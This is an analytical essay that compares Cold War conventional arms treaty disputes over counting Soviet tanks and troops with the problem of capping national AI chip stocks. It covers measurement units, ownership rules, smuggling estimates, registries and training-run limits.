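The argument over the remaining 5,500 items lasted for months. When the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, refused to change his position in December 1990, the American negotiator, James Woolsey, told him that Washington would accept that position "over my dead body!" President Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate. Moscow had been able to draft Poland's figures during the MBFR talks, but now all 21 other signatories, including Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia, rejected the Soviet interpretation.

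In May 1991 Mikhail Gorbachev sent his chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, to Washington and ordered him not to come home until he had settled the matter, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*. The General Staff had strongly opposed counting the weapons. The two governments agreed on terms, and the Soviet Union announced them in Vienna on 14 June.

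The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements* contains the American government's commentary on the terms. The naval infantry and coastal defence forces could keep their 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 pieces of artillery. In return, the Soviet Union would reduce its other holdings by the same numbers to stay within its treaty limits. The Strategic Rocket Forces could keep up to 1,701 armoured personnel carriers outside the limits, on the ground that these were for internal security. From then on, all equipment of the limited types on land in the area would count towards the limits, whichever organisation held it, unless the agreements named an exception.

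Neither government had to admit that it had misread the treaty. The drafters avoided saying whether the treaty already limited the disputed weapons by inventing the phrase equipment "in the Treaty-limited categories". The compromise was possible because both sides accepted the figure of 933 tanks and disagreed only about whether to count them. Negotiators in Vienna could not make a similar compromise over the disputed Soviet soldiers, because the East denied that they existed.

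Even the settlement depended on fine definitions. Soviet crews would convert 753 of the MT-LB armoured vehicles by removing the seats on one side and welding in ammunition racks. This made each one a "look-alike", which the treaty did not limit. The Soviet Union said it had already converted 8,900 others.

### A limit on soldiers after all

Manpower remained an issue in the negotiations. Washington and Moscow had agreed on limits of 225,000 American and 195,000 Soviet troops, but dropped them as East European governments pressed the Soviet army to leave. When the 22 states signed the CFE Treaty, they also promised not to increase their total peacetime strength during the next round of talks. Newly united Germany said it would reduce its forces to 370,000.

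The next round produced CFE-1A, which 29 states signed in Helsinki on 10 July 1992. Its full text is in the Federation of American Scientists' *Concluding Act of the Negotiation on Personnel Strength of Conventional Armed Forces*. The agreement limited full-time, land-based military personnel in Europe, including those in headquarters, rear services and air defence. Reservists counted if they served more than 90 consecutive days. It excluded internal security forces, troops under United Nations command and most naval personnel.

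These rules avoided several of the arguments of the 1970s. The agreement counted ground and air personnel in one total, so it no longer mattered whether an air defence crew belonged to the ground or air forces. States also had to report the size of their internal security forces, although the agreement did not limit them. If a government moved a unit into an exempt organisation, its personnel would still count for at least a year. The transfer of the three Soviet divisions had probably prompted this rule.

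Each state chose its own limit. Russia set 1,450,000 for its forces west of the Urals, Ukraine 450,000, Germany 345,000, the United States 250,000 and Poland 234,000. Four former Soviet republics had not entered a number when they signed. Bonn had refused national ceilings throughout the Vienna talks, but it could accept one that it had chosen itself and that came with limits for the other signatories.

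A state could also raise its limit by giving notice and an explanation. The new limit took effect after 42 days unless another state objected. An objection could lead to a conference, which would "seek to decide" on a number. Unlike the CFE Treaty, which was legally binding, the agreement was "politically binding", so breaking it would have diplomatic consequences but would not violate international law.

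Once the limits took effect, 40 months after the CFE Treaty, states would report most of their personnel by brigade or regiment, with map coordinates. This was more detail than the East had been willing to give in Vienna. But the numbers were for authorised peacetime strength, which, under the text, would "approximate" the number of people serving. A state would report 4,000 for a brigade with 4,000 authorised posts and 3,400 soldiers. Western analysts had spent years trying to measure this difference in Pact units, and the new agreement allowed it.

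CFE-1A created no inspections of its own. Inspectors who visited a site to count equipment would be told how many people served there and why, if the number differed from the latest report. They could ask which buildings were barracks or dining halls and add comments to their own report, but soldiers did not have to assemble to be counted.

This agreement shows that governments can limit manpower without an agreed starting count, but its limit was much less demanding. It did not require parity or equal reductions, so an error in one state's figures did not change the cuts another had to make.

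### The new unit and the new Soviet policy

Including equipment in the Vienna talks had not been enough to secure an agreement, because the East accepted that weapons belonged there but refused unequal cuts.

Gorbachev dropped that refusal before the new talks began. In November 1987 he wrote to Frank von Hippel, an American physicist, that the side with more arms should make correspondingly larger cuts, according to a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists. In December 1988 he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe without waiting for a treaty. The following March, Shevardnadze said Moscow would consider any verification measure on a reciprocal basis. In May the Pact accepted overall ceilings for ground weapons close to NATO's. *CFE Treaty*, an encyclopedia entry, says such an outcome would have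 been "inconceivable" if the Cold War had not been nearly over.

Under the new policy, Washington and Moscow could also agree on troop limits, of 225,000 and 195,000, at least for their own armies. Gorbachev's willingness to accept unequal cuts and inspection therefore seems to have done more than the change of unit to make a treaty possible. He still had to overrule his generals in 1991 to save the treaty.

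Whether the limits applied to soldiers or tanks had more influence on how strict they could be. Between 1990 and 1992, largely the same governments accepted legally binding limits and on-site counts for tanks, but only self-chosen ceilings and approximate figures for soldiers. Politics may explain some of this difference, since the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had both dissolved by the time of CFE-1A and there was less need to balance the two alliances. The difficulty of counting people is probably another reason.

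By the end of 1995 the parties had destroyed or converted more than 52,000 pieces of equipment under the CFE Treaty. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023, after disputes over NATO's enlargement, American bases and Russian troops in neighbouring states rather than over any new difficulty in counting its tanks.

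## The same problem in a cap on national compute stocks

Developers train and run AI models on specialised chips, and the most capable models need many thousands of them. Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit AI development by controlling this hardware. One possible measure is a cap on national compute stocks, which would limit the number of AI chips each country holds or their combined computing capacity. Governments would have to agree on what to count, which chips belong to which country, and how many each country has at the start.

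Chips are more like tanks than soldiers, because they are equipment that an inspector can recognise and count. Even so, public estimates of who holds chips are less precise than American analysts thought their estimates of Pact troops were.

### Four ways to measure the same stock

A treaty could count chips, but chips differ widely in performance. In 2024 Nvidia, the American company whose products make up most of the world's AI computing capacity, mainly sold the H100 and its close relatives. The B200, which followed at the end of that year, performs about 2.5 times as many operations per second as the H100.

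Researchers therefore often count chips in units of one standard model. *AI Chip Owners*, a public database from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives stocks in "H100-equivalents". It divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI work, by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

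A treaty could also limit total operations per second. This is the same measure without the division, but the treaty would have to name a number format, because most chips are about half as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones. American export controls deal with this by using "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits. According to IFP, an American think tank, the H100 exceeds the export threshold on this measure almost tenfold.

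The fourth unit is electrical power, which outsiders can sometimes observe without entering the building. The table compares two imaginary countries in all four units. The power figures use Epoch AI's estimates of 1,472 watts per H100 and 2,080 watts per B200, which include the servers around the chips.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 H100s | 60,000 B200s |
| H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 150,000 |
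| 8-bit operations per second | 2 × 10²⁰ | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Power | 147 megawatts | 125 megawatts |

North has two-thirds more chips than South, but South has 50 percent more computing capacity. A ceiling of 80,000 chips would require North to give up 20,000 chips and would require no cuts from South. A ceiling of 120,000 H100-equivalents would require South to give up 12,000 of its B200s and would require no cuts from North. Both governments could therefore accept an equal ceiling in principle and still disagree about which of them had to cut.

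The choice of unit also affects what a country can do once the limit is set. Under a power limit, North could replace its H100s with B200s and gain 77 percent more computing capacity without using any more electricity. Negotiators would also have to decide where to measure power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases its power figures on the chips' ratings and notes that whole data centres draw roughly twice as much.

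H100-equivalents are probably the best of these units for a ceiling, but they are an imperfect measure because a chip's real performance also depends on its memory, its connections to other chips, and the job. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that the world's 8-bit capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks, had grown 4.6 times. Each unit of 8-bit capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. A country could stay at its ceiling and still gain capacity by changing its chips. A head count of soldiers had a similar gap because it left out their tanks.

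### Which chips belong to a country

Old chips would be a fairly small problem. The stock has grown so quickly that the last two years of shipments make up most of it, and Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips. Consumer graphics chips are harder to classify because people buy them for games but can also use them for AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and leaves consumer chips out of its analysis. But it warns that new training methods, which need less communication between chips, could make consumer chips more useful to someone evading a treaty.

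Chips in storage tend to be new, so they can add more computing capacity than the same number of installed chips. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, had about 497,000 installed at the end of 2025, equal in computing capacity to 781,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that chips waiting for a data centre raised the total to about 520,000, which increased the number of chips by 5 percent and the computing capacity by 9 percent. Nvidia held inventory worth $21 billion. A treaty would probably have to count stored chips, as the CFE Treaty counted stored tanks, because a country could otherwise keep an uncounted reserve in warehouses.

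Military chips would create a conflict between completeness and secrecy. If a treaty exempted them, a government could transfer civilian chips to its defence ministry, as the Soviet Union transferred three army divisions to its naval and coastal forces. If the treaty included them, armed forces would have to reveal how much computing capacity they had and perhaps where it was. The East objected to a similar disclosure when the West asked for troop figures by division.

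The largest boundary problem concerns chips that one country's firm owns, another country hosts and a third country's firm uses. Suppose a Singaporean company owns 10,000 chips in a Malaysian data centre and rents them to a Chinese developer. The chips would count toward Singapore's total under an ownership rule, Malaysia's under a location rule and China's under a rule based on use. None of the three governments would have to declare them if each chose the rule that suited it, and all three would count them if each used the broadest definition.

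Such arrangements are common. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud companies own nearly all the computing capacity they supply to the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI has had to build separate databases for owners, users and imports. In June 2025, Fortune wrote that Chinese engineers had reportedly flown to Malaysia with hard drives of data, planning to build models on Nvidia chips there and bring the models home. American export rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, with some restrictions on users and purposes.

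A rule that counts chips by location would be the easiest to inspect, since inspectors could visit them. But it would let a country near its limit place new chips in a friendly neighbour and use them over the internet. Tanks moved beyond the Urals took time to bring back, whereas a developer can use a distant data centre almost immediately.

The last group consists of chips imported in breach of American export controls. China might not want to declare these, because doing so could expose their suppliers and confirm American accusations. It might not even know how many there are, since selling such chips is legal inside China and nobody may have recorded the total. In Vienna, by contrast, each government presumably knew how many soldiers it was paying. A treaty could make honesty easier by counting every chip regardless of how it arrived, much as the 1991 settlement counted disputed Soviet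 weapons without determining who had misread the treaty.

### What outsiders can estimate

Official figures for national compute stocks seem to be scarce. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data to chart AI computing capacity by country. They described the Chinese figures as lower bounds because the data covered only verified systems and China revealed little about its computing infrastructure.

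Epoch AI starts with sales, which for Nvidia it estimates by dividing reported revenue by estimated prices. It then assigns the chips to buyers using company statements, analysts' reports and spending figures. It repeats the calculation many times with different plausible inputs to get a range. Most of its 90 percent ranges for sales run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to about 1.5 times it.

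The table gives some of the results for about the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents.

| | Central estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| World | 20.2 million | |
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | about 14.3 million | |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | 1.12 million | |
| Smuggled to China, 2024–2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| CoreWeave, installed chips | 781,000 | 758,000 to 805,000 |
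| xAI | 550,000 | |

The world total and the Chinese figure come from Koopmanschap and Barten, who took them from Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten call the units "chips", but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI attributes 71 percent of the world's computing capacity, or about 14.3 million H100-equivalents, to the five American companies. Adding CoreWeave and the AI developer xAI gives 15.7 million, exactly the number Koopmanschap and Barten say was traced to named owners. Treaty negotiators would need to distinguish the two units more carefully, since a million TPUv7 chips would count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

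CoreWeave's range is narrow because the company tells investors how much power its data centres have and, in some years, how many chips, whereas the range for smuggled chips is wide because nobody involved wants to publish anything. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) made two estimates. The first was based on indictments and press reports, which described almost 300,000 H100-equivalents leaving legal supply chains, and on the assumption that the authorities and journalists had detected about a quarter of such trade. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by how much each might sell. The central results were 530,000 and 700,000 respectively, and a weighted blend gave 660,000.

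The detection rate is mostly a guess. Epoch AI based it partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. Many of the allegations have not been proven in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Still, the two methods agree fairly well given how little evidence there is.

Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated that 378,000 chips were smuggled, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000. The gap is 23 percent in chips but 47 percent in H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were B200s and other new models. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the country's total an unanswered question and attempts to estimate it, first from supply and then from what Chinese models would need.

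Epoch AI estimates that China had 1.12 million H100-equivalents without smuggled chips and about 1.78 million with them, or 59 percent more. By comparison, the Western count of Pact ground troops in 1976 was 19 percent above the Eastern one. Given the uncertainty about smuggling, the Chinese total could be anywhere from 1.4 million to 2.7 million, and this range does not include any error in the estimate of legal purchases and Chinese production. The range is much wider than the margins American analysts had claimed for Pact forces in 1973, though intelligence agencies may have much better figures for chips than the public does.

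Customs records offer a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. These shares measure where chips went, so the 72 percent is not the same measure as the 71 percent that five American companies own. The customs records are also inconsistent. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI calls this pattern consistent with smuggling.

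### Declarations and registries in recent proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals shows how far researchers have considered an initial count. Seven proposals include a registry of chip locations, and six would track chip production. Six would use satellites to look for hidden sites, five would protect whistleblowers, and two include caps on chip production. The comparison has no category for a ceiling on a country's total stock, so a national cap modelled on MBFR is a less common idea than it may appear.

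Another reason the proposals need an inventory is that they mostly aim to restrict what people do with chips, for instance by banning very large training runs, and inspectors cannot monitor chips they do not know about. In Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme, countries declare most of their existing chips when they join. Inspectors then monitor the declared sites, while governments search for whatever the declarations left out.

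*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offers one of the most detailed versions. Written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that believes advanced AI could cause human extinction, it proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

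To find existing chips, the coalition would combine mandatory reporting with sales records, intelligence, electricity data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. To go undetected, a false declaration would therefore have to be consistent with several independent sources.

Satellites can reliably detect data centres only at about 600 times the proposed limit of 16 H100-equivalents or more. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which satellites can usually recognise. At a site with 1,000, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In one open test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

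Electricity records have a similar problem, because the world has 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts and many other buildings use as much power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could go unnoticed if its owner hid it. They acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis, and that they have not examined how the United States and China would check each other.

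Epoch AI's public survey of large data centres has so far located about 15 percent of the world's compute stock. Epoch AI has traced more than three-quarters of the stock to an owner, but an inspector could know that Microsoft owns a chip without knowing which building it is in.

### Where chips are easier to count, and where they are harder

The strongest reason for optimism is that few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese firm, makes almost all of the advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory those processors need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. A government cannot secretly make advanced chips the way it can call up more soldiers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to remain true for the next few years.

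If inspectors tracked all new production, the hidden stock could not grow after a treaty began, so negotiators would have to settle the baseline only once. Chips might still go missing on their way to customers, but inspectors would know how many had left the factory.

Production also leaves several kinds of evidence that can be compared. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes checking estimated chip sales against supplies of memory, wafers and packaging. Epoch AI says its annual results agree with those of several independent analysts. In late 2024, about 38 percent of the memory supply did not match the chips in the database, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before new export controls. A treaty that tracked only finished chips might miss such stockpiles.

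Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. The allegation that the other 50,000 went to China remains unproven. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that traced diverted chips in trade records, thinks its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. But by comparing a sales record with an inventory, an outsider could at least tell how many chips were missing and from which company. Outsiders could never do the same for Polish soldiers during the MBFR talks.

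Rapid growth makes the count harder. The world's stock has recently grown by a factor of 2.6 a year, or about 8 percent a month, so two countries that counted their chips a month apart could produce noticeably different totals for that reason alone. The armies in Central Europe changed size far more slowly. Any declaration would need a common date and frequent updates, at least until growth stopped.

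Chips are small and valuable enough to smuggle, and they keep working for several years. A thousand hidden sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents each would count as much toward a national cap as one site with a million, but satellites would probably miss nearly all of the smaller sites. As long as the legal stock keeps growing, an old hidden reserve matters less each year. A strict cap would stop that growth, so the reserve would remain important.

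Commercial secrecy is easier to overcome. Companies rarely publish exact sales, but a government can order its own companies to report. Sharing the reports would be harder. American companies sell many of the chips that China uses, so China would have to trust their records or produce its own. A full inventory could also show a rival which developers were expanding and where.

In one respect, a common ceiling might be easier for chips than it was for troops in Vienna, where the side with the disputed total was also supposed to make the larger cut. Much of the doubt about chips concerns China, whose stock is far smaller than America's. Under an equal ceiling of 5 million H100-equivalents, China would be well below the limit even by the highest estimate above, so the dispute over smuggled chips would not affect anyone's reductions. If the treaty counted by ownership, the five American companies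 alone would have to give up about 9 million H100-equivalents.

A ceiling of 1.5 million would bring back the old problem, because China would have nothing to remove by the low estimate and 1.2 million to remove by the high one. The lower the ceiling, the more the starting count would matter for China, though the larger difficulty would probably be persuading the United States to accept any equal limit.

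### Rules that do not need a national total

A limit on new production would avoid the initial count, because inspectors would record only chips made from a chosen date onward. It would work much like the freezes proposed in Vienna. Like the equal percentage cuts also proposed there, it would preserve whatever lead one side already had. China might well object that the rule made the American advantage permanent. A production limit would also do nothing about dangerous uses of existing chips.

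Rules on single training runs instead limit the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, regardless of who owns the chips or how many the country has. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Two other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison set the ban threshold at 10²⁷.

Applying such a rule does not require adding up a national stock, but inspectors still need to know about every group of chips large enough to break it. The table shows how long hidden clusters would take to reach the two limits if each H100 ran at half its rated 8-bit speed, or about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and fast connections linked the chips.

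| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months |

With a limit of 10²⁷ operations, governments could tolerate many small errors in the inventory, because only very large hidden clusters would be an urgent danger. A site that satellites would probably miss could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ in less than two weeks. As better algorithms let developers achieve the same results with fewer operations, a treaty would probably have to lower its limit, which would require a more complete inventory.

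A high limit on training therefore depends less on an accurate starting count than a national cap does. A country with 50,000 undeclared chips scattered among small sites would be over a national cap but might be unable to use them for a prohibited training run. A low training limit loses most of this advantage.

### What governments have proposed

No government appears to have proposed a reciprocal ceiling on national compute stocks. The eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare all come from researchers and campaigners. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in late 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist.

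The official measure closest to a cap on national compute stocks was probably the "AI diffusion" rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It would have given most countries a basic allowance of advanced chips, equal to about 50,000 H100s each from 2025 to 2027, with exceptions. The limit covered new exports, so enforcing it did not require counting the chips a country already had. It placed no limit on the United States. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect.

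American policy has otherwise concentrated on who may buy chips. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it required licences for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, but it lifted the requirement in July. China then restricted H20 imports. The United States has since approved licences for the more powerful H200, but Nvidia had shipped none to China under them by the end of January 2026. According to Epoch AI's notes on chip components, exporters must show that sales to China will not reduce the supply available to American customers.

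These controls have led Washington to seek some of the information that a registry would contain. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and that he had formed a task force to tighten the rules (Fortune, 2025). But Washington was asking another government to help keep chips from a third country. China would have to join a mutual declaration voluntarily, and it would have little reason to reveal its stock while Washington could use the figures to improve its export controls.
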